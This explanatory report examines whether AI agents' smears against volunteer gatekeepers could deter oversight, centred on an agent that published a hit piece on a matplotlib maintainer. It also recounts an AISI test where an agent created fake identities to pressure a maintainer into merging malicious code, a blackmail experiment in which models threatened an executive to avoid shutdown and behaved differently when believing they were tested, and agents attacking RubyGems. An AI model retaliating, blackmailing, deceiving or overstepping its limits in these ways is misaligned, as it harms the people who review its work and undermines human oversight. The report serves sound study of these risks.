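# Whether AI-driven smears against individuals could deter people from gatekeeping roles

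## The argument, the opposing view and the terms they use

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, rejected a piece of code from an AI agent, roughly a language model that someone has given tools and a goal and left to work. Programmers use matplotlib to draw charts in Python and download it about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it vouches for it, so the refusal was routine. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then searched through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". Matplotlib never merged the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh described himself as the target of an influence operation against a "supply chain gatekeeper", meaning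 someone who decides what gets into software that much other software depends on.

A single hostile blog post about one volunteer is a small event, but the two sides disagree about what would happen if such posts became common. On one view, called the deterrence argument here, many attacks on individuals would together discourage people from reviewing, reporting and regulating, which would weaken the checks on AI agents. On the other, called the local-harm view, the attacks would hurt their targets, but institutions could still do their work. Neither side has many documented cases to draw on yet. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who researches online communities, wrote that he expected harassment by agents to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

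### Terms

"AI agent" has several definitions. Simon Willison, a software developer, thinks of agents as language models calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly describes "scaffolding" software that connects the model to things like a web browser. How closely anyone is watching the agent also matters for the present question, so "AI agent" here means a language model with tools and a goal that acts over many steps with little human direction.

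The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, and is usually not the company that built the model. MJ Rathbun's operator, who came forward anonymously, switched between models from several companies and, by the operator's own account, often answered the agent's reports with instructions like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh, who published that statement in the fourth post of his series, put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Which of these is true matters a great deal for deciding whom to hold responsible, a problem that CSET had foreseen. It matters less for deterrence, because a reviewer can fear being the subject of the next post without knowing who or what will write it.

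A gatekeeper is a person whose role includes refusing, exposing or sanctioning something, such as a code maintainer, peer reviewer, journalist or official. The post about Shambaugh used "gatekeeping" as a term of abuse, as many people do, but this report uses it neutrally. Many gatekeepers are unpaid, and not only in software. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* used the matplotlib case to make actuaries think about their own profession, where volunteers run the qualifying exams and discipline rule-breakers. Volunteers can quit and lose very little, which is one reason to worry about them in particular.

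A smear is a public accusation that is meant to damage a person's reputation and is false or misleading in important respects. It can still contain a good deal of truth. Shambaugh did close the request because an AI agent had sent it, but the post attributed a misleading motive to him and included some invented details. When the writer is a language model, it seems best to judge what the text is "meant to" do by its evident purpose, without settling whether a model can intend anything. The definition excludes fair criticism. If an agent published accurate evidence that a reviewer was rejecting good work out of spite, the reviewer might well be deterred, but that would not be a problem.

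A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from legitimate conduct because they fear a penalty for it. The penalty need not be legal, and the people who hold back need not ever suffer it.

Frightened gatekeepers can hold back in three ways. They can leave the role or decline to take it up (exit). They can stay but avoid the subjects or statements that draw attacks (self-silencing). Or they can stay and approve what they would otherwise have refused (leniency), which is what the post about Shambaugh pressed for. These responses differ in how easily other people can see them. A resignation leaves a vacancy, and somebody will eventually notice the growing queue. Self-silencing is harder to notice because the only sign is something missing, such as an article that nobody wrote. Leniency looks exactly like ordinary approval. A maintainer who approves a dubious change to avoid a row leaves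 the same record as one who liked it, and nobody looks for a replacement because the post is still filled. Counting resignations would therefore miss much of what the deterrence argument predicts, perhaps including the most harmful effects.

### The deterrence argument in five links

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents attack people who block them.
2. The attacks hurt.
3. Onlookers who hold similar roles, or might have taken one up, change their conduct.
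4. Institutions fail to make up the loss.
5. Oversight of AI agents suffers, and perhaps social order with it.

Onlookers carry most of the weight. If an attack moved only its target, then a thousand attacks would cost at most a thousand gatekeepers, spread over the whole world of software, science, journalism and government. The argument gets its reach from the people who watch. A crude formula makes this plain:

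L = A × W × p × (1 − r)

Here L is the number of gatekeepers whose work is lost for good in a year. A is the number of attacks, W is the number of gatekeepers who hear about each one, and p is the share of those who change their conduct because of it. The share of the loss that institutions recover, by finding a replacement or having a colleague check the decision, is r. In an invented example, 1,000 attacks that each reach 50 gatekeepers, 2% of whom change their conduct, would affect the conduct of 1,000 people. If institutions recover 90% of that, the lasting loss is 100, and if they recover all of it, the loss is zero for any number of attacks.

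The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It counts people more than once when the same maintainers hear about many attacks. It also treats the quantities as independent, when a rise in A might lower p (people get used to the posts or stop believing them) or raise it (people start to expect that everyone will be attacked eventually). Including W is still useful, because W varies enormously between attacks, which talk of "many small attacks" can hide. A single attack covered by the international press may frighten more people than several hundred that hardly anyone reads.

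Because the quantities multiply, the argument fails if any one of them is close to zero. If agents almost never attack the people who block them, gatekeepers have little to fear, and Krueger (2026) was too quick to call the matplotlib case and two others "a pattern" in *Rogue AI is already here*. In one of the other cases, an agent deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it to stop. In the other, an agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Both are alarming, but neither involved an attack on the reputation of someone who had refused an agent something, so only the matplotlib case is relevant here.

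Attacks could deter people even if they do little damage. Shambaugh changed his mind about how well the attack on him had worked. In a line from his first post that Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* quoted, he called it "ineffectual", though he thought it would work "against the right person". Within days, in a follow-up called *More Things Have Happened*, he wrote that it had been effective, since about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. The two verdicts are compatible, because the agent's post persuaded readers but did not get the code accepted. For the deterrence argument to hold, the target need only lose something that other people would not want to lose. Strictly, even that isn't necessary, because onlookers act on the harm they believe in. A post that did its target no lasting damage could still scare people who never heard how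 the story ended.

If the attacks hurt their targets but don't deter onlookers, the damage is limited to the targets. Even if onlookers are deterred, the damage goes no further if the institution compensates for them. Weaker gatekeeping also may not weaken oversight of AI, since many gatekeepers have nothing to do with AI agents. For example, a journal that lost its medieval history referees would have a serious problem, but the loss wouldn't affect AI oversight.

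If any step in this argument is false, the argument fails, but oversight could still be at risk because AI agents can wear gatekeepers down without smearing them. Shambaugh said matplotlib was already struggling with a surge of poor contributions made possible by coding agents, well before any agent insulted anyone. A maintainer who quits may be tired rather than afraid, so departures from exposed roles are evidence of deterrence only if something connects them to fear of attack.

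### The local-harm view

In its strongest short form, the local-harm view is that a gatekeeping institution does not depend on the courage of any one gatekeeper. It has rules written before the dispute, colleagues who can take over a decision, and a public that can hear both sides. On this view, an attack on the person who refused a request therefore does not overturn the refusal. The target may have a miserable month, or much worse, and deserves help. But the institution continues to refuse what it would have refused anyway, and after the first few attacks it gets better at protecting its people.

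Someone who holds the opposing view can grant that AI agents attack people who block them and that the attacks hurt. But they think institutions make up for the gatekeeping work that is lost, so oversight does not suffer the predicted damage. Many would also deny that onlookers change their conduct much, but their position holds even if they are wrong about that, as long as institutions recover the work.

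The matplotlib case fits the view rather well. Shambaugh was applying a project policy, so if he had resigned, the next maintainer would have had the same grounds for closing the pull request. Other developers on the project saw what was happening, and one of them, Tim Hoffmann, urged the agent to behave and to try to understand the project's policy on generative AI, according to the news report reposted as SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*.

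Some of the best support for the local-harm view comes from Shambaugh, although he does not hold it. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and printed quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error and its reporter apologised. In the third post of his series, Shambaugh called the episode "an example of these systems working". He also wrote that his rebuttal had got the truth out, "for now".

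He had two reservations about how far the case generalizes. First, he was an unusually well-prepared target because he knew how such agents worked, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had time to write a reply the same day. Most people would have none of these advantages. Second, the correction at Ars Technica worked because there was a named reporter and a publication that could lose readers. An agent with an anonymous operator has neither. The episode is therefore decent evidence that a newsroom can correct its own mistakes, but weaker evidence that anyone can correct mistakes made by an agent.

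### What is supposed to be at stake

Shambaugh's own claim is different from the deterrence argument. He wrote that the story "is about our systems of reputation, identity, and trust breaking down". In his account, hiring, journalism, law and public debate all rest on the assumptions that a reputation is hard to build and hard to destroy, that actions can be traced to an individual, and that bad behaviour therefore has consequences. Agents that nobody can trace undo those assumptions. This claim depends little on fear. Shambaugh could be right even if no reviewer were afraid, because employers might no longer be able to tell a deserved bad reputation from a manufactured one. Maintainers could also quietly stop refusing contributions while reputation survives as an institution, so evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

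His posts also move quickly between outcomes of very different size, and many others do the same. He wrote that one person with a hundred agents "can affect thousands", and a few paragraphs later he described a threat to the "entire system". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* put the largest version in its headline. The discussion covers at least three different outcomes.

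Smears can harm many people without making any institution work less well. The harm adds up, so smearing a thousand people is roughly a thousand times as bad as smearing one. If those people belong to a thousand different projects, and each has colleagues who carry on, the local-harm view is correct, even though the total suffering is great.

Whether an institution has been weakened is a separate question, which can be judged from its work. A weakened institution lets through things it used to catch, takes much longer to catch them, or stops looking at certain subjects. The number of victims is a poor guide. A single smear could be enough if it drove away the only reviewer of a small but widely used piece of software, whereas a large newspaper might keep working normally after fifty.

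Social disorder, a larger problem still, would mean that people across a society could no longer count on common rules or agree on basic facts well enough to settle their disputes peacefully. Even several weakened institutions do not amount to that. If Matplotlib started accepting worse code, the result would be bugs, possibly serious ones because many programs depend on it, but people could still settle disputes in court. Disorder would require many institutions to fail at about the same time, with nothing to replace them.

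There is some reason to take that possibility seriously. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* examines how agents may affect democratic institutions that are already under strain, and an institution with few reserves will recover less of what it loses (a low r, in the formula above). But the paper also says that agents "may be cure as well as cause", and it has a section on designing agents to strengthen those institutions. A claim of social disorder therefore needs much more evidence than a claim that an institution has weakened, and a long list of smeared individuals would not by itself establish either.

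## What AI agents have done to people who blocked them

The first premise of the deterrence argument is that AI agents attack people who block them. In the matplotlib case, an agent almost certainly wrote and published such an attack, although a human may have asked for it. The other evidence comes from tests in which agents pressured people in other ways. The set-up of those tests made bad behaviour more likely.

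### From a refused contribution to an apology

The dispute started over a small task. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib sometimes used a slow way of joining columns of numbers when a faster one was available, and he wrote this up, with timings, for somebody else to fix. He later explained that the write-up took him longer than the fix would have. Matplotlib keeps some easy tasks, including this one, for beginners, who learn by doing something useful while the maintainers guide them. Shambaugh saw no point in guiding an agent that would soon be gone.

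The agent MJ Rathbun took up the task on 10 February 2026. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes a first attempt in which a script replaced all 52 uses of the slow function, in 20 files. The project's automatic checks failed almost at once, because the replacement doesn't work for every shape of array. The agent then cut its change down to three places. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the opening of the request, in which the agent promised speed-ups of 24% and 36% and credited the timings to Shambaugh's write-up of the task.

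Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the task was meant for human contributors. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's published log of what it did next, lists a search of Shambaugh's profile and past work that turned up at least seven performance improvements matplotlib had accepted from him. The agent used these to accuse him of hypocrisy, since the project had accepted his 25% speed-up but rejected the agent's 36% one. Under the heading "Counterattack", the log describes how the agent wrote a post making this accusation, published it on its own website and linked to it from the closed request.

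Shambaugh had found and measured the 36% improvement, so the post used his own work as evidence that he feared a better programmer.

The post was about 1,100 words long. According to Shambaugh, the agent had also looked up personal information about him on the wider internet and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The post was right that he had closed the request without reviewing the code. The maintainers later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, but that can't have been the reason for the earlier refusal.

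The log ends with the agent's plans to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. An appeal would have been a legitimate way to contest the decision, but the agent listed it only as something to consider after the attack. The plan to document incidents is more worrying as a deterrent, because it could have produced a running list of people who had refused an agent. The agent doesn't seem to have carried out that plan, and by Shambaugh's account it attacked nobody else.

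The agent also apologised, in a post dated 11 February, the same day as the attack. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text. The agent called its response "personal and unfair", accepted that maintainers set limits for good reasons, and promised to read a project's policies before contributing. The apology may not show remorse, since a language model that had just received a lot of angry comments might well produce such a text whatever was going on inside it. Afterwards the agent went on sending code to other projects, and the attack stayed online. The apology did little for Shambaugh, because anyone who searched for his name could still find the accusation.

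### Who was responsible

The operator came forward six days after the attack with a statement, which Shambaugh published. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep it from leaking the operator's personal data, but took no similar precautions to protect anyone else. The agent was meant to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It set its own reminders to check for replies.

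The operator had also told the agent to blog often, because reading a blog was more convenient than getting messages. The agent therefore had a public platform before it had a dispute with anyone. The operator denied asking for the attack or reading it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

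Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own computer. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain-text file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, and not stand down when it was right. The file prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, and the file contains none.

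It isn't clear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's default version includes text inviting the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thought some lines sounded human and others read like AI text. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!", for example, is unlikely to have come from a language model. Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator wrote some combative lines and the agent added more.

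Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that nobody had told the agent to attack him or approved the post. His most striking evidence is a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. Using a method sent by a reader, Robert Lehmann, he found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack appearing eight hours in.

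Hardly any human could stay active around the clock like that, so the record is strong evidence against a human posing as an agent. It is much weaker evidence on whether the operator told the agent to retaliate, because an operator could type "hit back at him" in a minute and the agent would then carry on as before.

Shambaugh had other reasons to think the agent had probably acted on its own. The research and long posts came too fast for a person to have done them by hand, and their style was quite unlike the operator's. Nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread. A troll would probably have attacked more than one person, and wouldn't have apologised.

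Shambaugh also listed the contrary evidence. Nobody has verified who the operator is, the messages between operator and agent are not public, and the statement and the instruction file could both be made up. The operator had an obvious incentive to play down their part and waited almost a week to say anything. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. That would be a financial motive, though Shambaugh suspected unconnected opportunists. On the possibility that a human posed as the agent, he cited a Tsinghua University estimate that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

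Others were more doubtful that the agent had acted on its own. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but pointed out that anyone could easily prompt a bot to do it while staying in full control. The security writer Schneier (2026) passed on the story in *Malicious AI*, and a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post, signing as Évelyne, suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally.

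Seventy-five per cent looks somewhat high. The activity record is the best evidence, but it is hardly relevant to whether the operator gave the order, and most of the evidence that is relevant comes from the operator. Still, any other number would be difficult to defend with much confidence.

The number of attacks to expect depends on whether agents smear people unprompted or only when their operators ask. If agents do it unprompted, the number will grow with the number of agents in use. If operators have to ask, it depends on how many people want to hurt someone and would rather have a machine do it, which could change quite differently from the number of agents.

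### The comments and the fabricated quotations

Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of commenters took the agent's side is an informal count of the comments he happened to see. He didn't say how many there were or how he sorted them, and a person under attack is likely to notice the hostile ones. He added that the agent's supporters mostly turned up where somebody had linked directly to its blog, and less where people had read his own post or the full exchange on GitHub. The share would then depend a good deal on who posted which link where. Some commenters may not have been people. One comment under the same post is signed by "Ember", which introduced itself as an OpenClaw agent. The estimate does establish that the agent's post persuaded some readers.

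Ars Technica published its article with the invented quotations on Friday 13 February. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, and he guessed that one had failed to load the page and made up plausible quotations. In one of them, he appeared to warn that inaccurate content can become part of a "persistent public record".

Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, called the fabrication "a serious failure of our standards". The editors had reviewed the site's recent work and found no other instances. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* publicized the retraction more widely, and later that month Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that the site had fired the reporter. Accounts differ slightly on when the site removed the article. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* said it did so two days after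 publication, while a reader of Shambaugh's blog quoted an Ars staff member who had announced the removal on the Friday.

The retraction also did some damage. Some people took it to mean that the whole story of the agent was false, so Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. This is not another case of an agent attacking someone who refused it, since no agent was retaliating against him here and the article was mostly sympathetic. But AI had now made things up about him twice, first through an agent that opposed him and then through a tool a reporter was using to tell his side.

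### Fake identities in a government test

In July 2026 another open-source maintainer came under pressure from an agent, this time by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents security puzzles, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations.

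In the most serious incident, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing the activity, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

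This was deceptive pressure rather than a smear, since AISI's account mentions no public accusation against the maintainer. A smear harms people who refuse, whereas a crowd of fake supporters makes refusal look unreasonable. A reviewer can be fooled into giving in to the crowd without being frightened. Maintainers who read about the fake identities could even become stricter with strangers. The incident supports the more general claim that an agent will sometimes pressure a person whose judgement stands between it and its goal, but it supports the deterrence argument less than it might first appear to.

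The conditions were also very permissive. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most that the models could do. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the puzzle had no solution within the rules, which pushed the agents towards solutions outside them. But agents also overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the full explanation. AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and remained unsure when, if ever, the agent treated the people it contacted as real.

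Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models had no incidents in their 44 combined runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so these percentages measure how often agents overstepped in any way, not how often they put pressure on a person.

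Both the matplotlib maintainers and the maintainer in the AISI incident did not give in, which fits the local-harm view. But AISI judged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several instances, and that human vigilance had stopped them, with no technical barrier in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### The blackmail experiment of 2025

Before either of these cases, researchers had seen models threaten people in fictional scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at an invented company. A model could learn from the emails that one of the executives planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model almost no way to protect itself or its assigned goal other than threatening to expose the affair.

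Most models resorted to blackmail in most trials of the version that produced the best-known figures. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in actual use, and Shambaugh recalled that the company called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

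These rates describe models from the first half of 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Running the same scenario on a current model would be weak evidence of how it behaves, because the scenario has been public since June 2025 and a newer model may well recognise it. A score of zero could mean that training had removed the behaviour or that the model had recognised the test. The figures for Claude Opus 4 show how much recognising a test can change the rate.

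The AISI incident is in one respect more informative about recent models than the blackmail experiment, because nobody designed it to elicit pressure on a person. Mythos 5 was about a year newer than the models in that experiment and still deceived people when the task was hard. But AISI was not testing for blackmail, and its agents had no secret to exploit and faced no threat of shutdown, so the incident doesn't show whether the 96% blackmail rate has fallen to 50% or to zero.

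Blackmail also fits the deterrence argument less well than a smear does. A blackmailer offers silence in return for compliance, so if the threat works, nobody else hears about it. In the formula from the previous section, W (the number of gatekeepers who hear about an attack) would be close to zero. Successful blackmail would weaken gatekeeping by making each target lenient, but it would not influence other gatekeepers unless some of the threats came to light.

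### How often this happens

Agents have also caused trouble for software projects in ways that shouldn't be counted as retaliation. In December 2025 the agents of AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals, sent prominent open-source developers unwanted messages as "acts of kindness". Willison thought the attack on Shambaugh was much worse, because AI Village had not tried to coerce anyone. In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, the site where Ruby programmers download software packages, with hundreds of malicious packages, and its staff had to stop new sign-ups. That attack targeted a service rather than a person who had refused an agent something.

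*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) relays a report by three researchers who concluded in September that OpenAI's agents were very likely responsible for the attack. Nobody had made the connection publicly for four months, and the researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems. Willison asked how many more incidents were waiting to be discovered. A count of smears by agents could lag in the same way, particularly where the target assumes that a human wrote the post.

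Even if the matplotlib smear were the only one so far, we would know very little about how often such attacks occur. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, a single observed case is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an expected number anywhere between about 0.03 and 5.6 over the same period, so the smear could be a freak event or one of several to expect each year.

Hidden cases widen the range further. If K is the number of known attacks and d is the share of attacks that become known, then the true number is

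A = K / d

With one known attack, the estimated total, A, is 2 if half of all attacks come to light and 100 if one in a hundred does. Nobody knows the share that comes to light, d, but it may be low, because the target has to work out that the author is an agent and then be willing to draw more attention to the accusation. Shambaugh recognized that an agent was behind the attack on him and wrote about it well enough to get international press coverage. Someone with a real secret, or no audience, might prefer to say nothing. On the other hand, an attack has to be public to work as a smear, and the first case was news partly because it was so strange, which would have helped any similar case get attention in the following weeks.

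Hidden attacks matter less for deterrence than their number suggests, because onlookers can't react to attacks they never hear about. The exception is an attack that succeeds without publicity because the target gives in. A list of known incidents would miss these successes, so we can't conclude from two maintainers who held firm that maintainers generally do.

How often refusing an agent leads to an attack depends on the number of refusals as well as the number of attacks. Shambaugh described a surge of contributions from coding agents, which suggests that there are many refusals, and most presumably end with a closed request and no blog post. Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects after February's quarrel without attacking anyone else. Refusals therefore probably seldom lead to attacks. But Shambaugh also noted that the software behind such agents was already on hundreds of thousands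 of computers, and even a small probability can produce many attacks if there are enough refusals. Hypothetically, if there were a million refusals a year and one in 10,000 led to an attack, there would be 100 attacks a year.

AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is no guide to what happens when an ordinary maintainer turns down an ordinary agent. The agents had their filters off and were working on a task that sometimes looked impossible. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could make others more likely.

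A researcher could measure more directly how often agents attack people who refuse their contributions. An answer to Matias's question about whether anyone is collecting examples would supply K. GitHub keeps closed requests and their replies public, so a researcher could sample refused contributions from accounts that identify themselves as agents and count how many led to a personal attack. The sample would miss agents that pass as human, but it would provide a measured rate for the first link of the argument, which is now a guess.

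## How a false accusation harms one person

The second premise of the deterrence argument is that when an AI agent publishes a false accusation against a reviewer who refused it something, the accusation hurts the reviewer. It might not hurt much, because a post can go unread for years. For the accusation to damage a reputation, strangers have to come across it, believe at least some of it, and still think worse of the reviewer after hearing the other side. AI makes accusations much easier to produce, but it helps less with these steps.

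### What AI makes cheaper

A person who wants to smear a stranger has to look for material, find a story that makes it seem damning, write it up and put it somewhere public. That could easily take an evening, and few people would give up an evening to get back at a volunteer who closed a pull request. Shambaugh similarly wrote that such targeted defamation had generally been a problem for public figures. The agent that attacked him did all the work in less than a day and, if the operator's account is true, without any effort from the operator.

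Shambaugh also wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post for someone who asked through their websites. That protection is probably weaker than it sounds. A reader signing as "ag" replied that people would ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination rather than explicitly for a smear.

An audience is harder to get, because a new blog has no readers. Rathbun linked to its post from the closed request, where the other maintainers would see it, but they were the people least likely to believe it, since they knew Shambaugh, knew the policy and could read the whole exchange. Rathbun's supporters mostly came from direct links to its blog, so the readers to worry about are strangers who have heard only one side. For more than forty years, psychologists have studied how such readers judge people.

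### What strangers make of an accusation

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues published experiments in which people read newspaper headlines about named individuals. *There was not, they did not*, a later paper on how people remember denials, quotes one of the accusations, "Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia". Other headlines turned the accusation into a question or denied it. Readers of the question or the denial thought worse of the man than readers of a neutral headline did, and in some cases the damage was as great as from the plain accusation. The effect was barely weaker when the source had a bad reputation, according to a summary of the same work in *The Future of Action Video Games in Psychological Research and Application*.

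Just asking whether someone has done wrong can do them a lot of harm. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, explained this by the rules of ordinary conversation. People don't normally ask whether a man has links to the Mafia unless they have some reason to, so listeners assume there is a reason and treat the question as weak evidence.

The post about Shambaugh also relied on suggestion, getting some facts right but attaching a damaging motive to them. *Why Does Misinformation Persist?* (Reynolds, 2020) describes research suggesting that implied falsehoods are harder to correct than explicit ones. This makes it difficult to answer an accusation of bad motive. Shambaugh had no way to document that he hadn't felt threatened, even though he could have disproved a wrong date with a link.

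Readers may believe an AI agent's accusation even if they distrust the source. In an experiment that PsyPost described, 30 people saw invented headlines about fictitious people, such as a report that someone had embezzled tax revenues, in screenshots of well-known German news sites. *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* reports that participants judged the people in negative headlines more harshly, and about equally so whether or not they trusted the site. The sample was small, but the gap between trusted and distrusted sites was only about 3% of the headlines' overall effect, and the margin of error makes a gap of more than a third of that effect unlikely.

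*People are strongly influenced by gossip even when it is explicitly untrustworthy* (Dolan, 2019) describes research in which words like "allegedly" did little to soften the effect of negative gossip. But the distrusted sources in these studies were newspapers and gossips, and readers might discount an accusation more if they knew it came from a bot.

An AI's writing skill may matter less than one would expect. Many of these experiments used plain, one-line accusations, and these still changed readers' opinions. Shambaugh thought the agent's post was well crafted and emotionally compelling, which presumably added to the harm, but a duller post might have done nearly as much. Experiments on whether AI-written arguments can change people's political views would not settle this, because people often already have a view on a political question but may know nothing about a stranger that they could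 weigh against an accusation. A direct test would give some readers an AI-written attack on a private person and others a human-written attack on the same person, show half of each group a reply as well, and ask everyone a week later whether they would work with the target.

### What a correction repairs

A false accusation can keep harming a person after it has been corrected. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) found in three experiments that negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes after they had completely stopped believing it, even when the correction came immediately.

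*Belief Echoes* (2014), Thorson's dissertation on the same subject, describes two ways this can happen. A nasty claim may make a stronger impression than its correction. Or a reader may accept that the claim is false but reason that, because someone made it, other bad things about the person are more likely to be true. The second process was more common when the claim suited the reader's politics.

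*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in two experiments, analysing responses from 437 Americans in one and 517 in the other. Participants read mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Some candidates faced an accusation of misconduct that a second post refuted with facts, while others faced no accusation. Every participant rated both kinds of candidate, so the researchers could compare how the same person rated accused and unaccused candidates.

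Immediately afterwards, participants gave lower ratings to the candidates whom the posts had accused and then cleared (d = −0.56 in the first experiment and −0.50 in the second). The d value is the average gap in ratings divided by how much that gap varied between participants. If the gaps followed a bell curve, a d of −0.56 would mean about 71% of participants rated the cleared candidates lower. Within half an hour d had shrunk to about −0.27, which corresponds to 61% of participants, but in the second experiment it was still −0.27 two days later. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain the gap, which remained when the researchers counted only the candidates whose posts a participant had remembered correctly.

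These were politicians, though, and people may be readier to think badly of them than of a volunteer programmer. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested accusations against an ordinary man. In each of three experiments, about 300 Americans read 27 short statements about a fictitious "John". Most were dull, such as that he likes to sing in the car. For some participants, one statement accused him of something bad, and some of them also read a later statement retracting it. The table compares John's likability with the score he got from participants who never saw the accusation.

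| Accusation against John | Change in likability with no retraction | Change in likability after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Only the dog accusation left damage that the researchers could distinguish from chance, although about a fifth of the original harm remained in both of the first two rows. The dog accusation was roughly twice as damaging to begin with, so a fifth of it was easier to detect. The pooled average across all three experiments was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09. That range is compatible both with a retraction that works perfectly and with one that leaves as much damage as remained from the dog accusation.

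A clear retraction probably repairs most of the harm to a private person, but less of the harm to a politician. A gatekeeper falls between the two. Shambaugh was a private individual, but he was accused of abusing a position of power, which many people will find easy to believe of anyone who turns down other people's work.

Mickelberg and colleagues suspected that accusations last longer when they fit what readers already believe. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept harming a person after a retraction, perhaps because it matched a stigma that readers already held. But one of them, Ullrich Ecker, had found with another colleague that the claim that a student had slapped his girlfriend had no effect once it was retracted. The 2025 experiments also included harmless details meant to make the accusations fit. For instance,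 readers who learned of the affair also learned that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist. Such details didn't reliably make the accusation last.

AI agents are good at finding harmless details about a person and building them into a story, but the story may do less to keep people believing a false accusation than an old prejudice would. That is mildly reassuring about AI. Readers who resent having had their own contributions refused may be the hardest to convince that the accusation was false, whatever the agent writes.

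### Why replying costs more than accusing

In the experiments, everyone assigned to see the retraction received it promptly, without any effort from John. A real target has to write the correction and find readers for it. Shambaugh attributed part of the agent's success to the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the idea that refuting nonsense takes much more work than producing it. Readers can't investigate every claim they come across.

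Arguments about motive can go on indefinitely, because any reason can look like an excuse. In his second post, Shambaugh answered people who wanted to know why he hadn't just merged the code if it was good. He took two paragraphs to answer this one-line question, covering the project's policy, the purpose of beginners' tasks and the later finding that the speed-up wasn't worth having. His explanation was reasonable, but it still gave sceptics something new to dispute. One reader objected that it contradicted itself, since a beginner who attempted the task would have been wasting their time too. Another reader had to point out that a beginner would at least have learned from the feedback.

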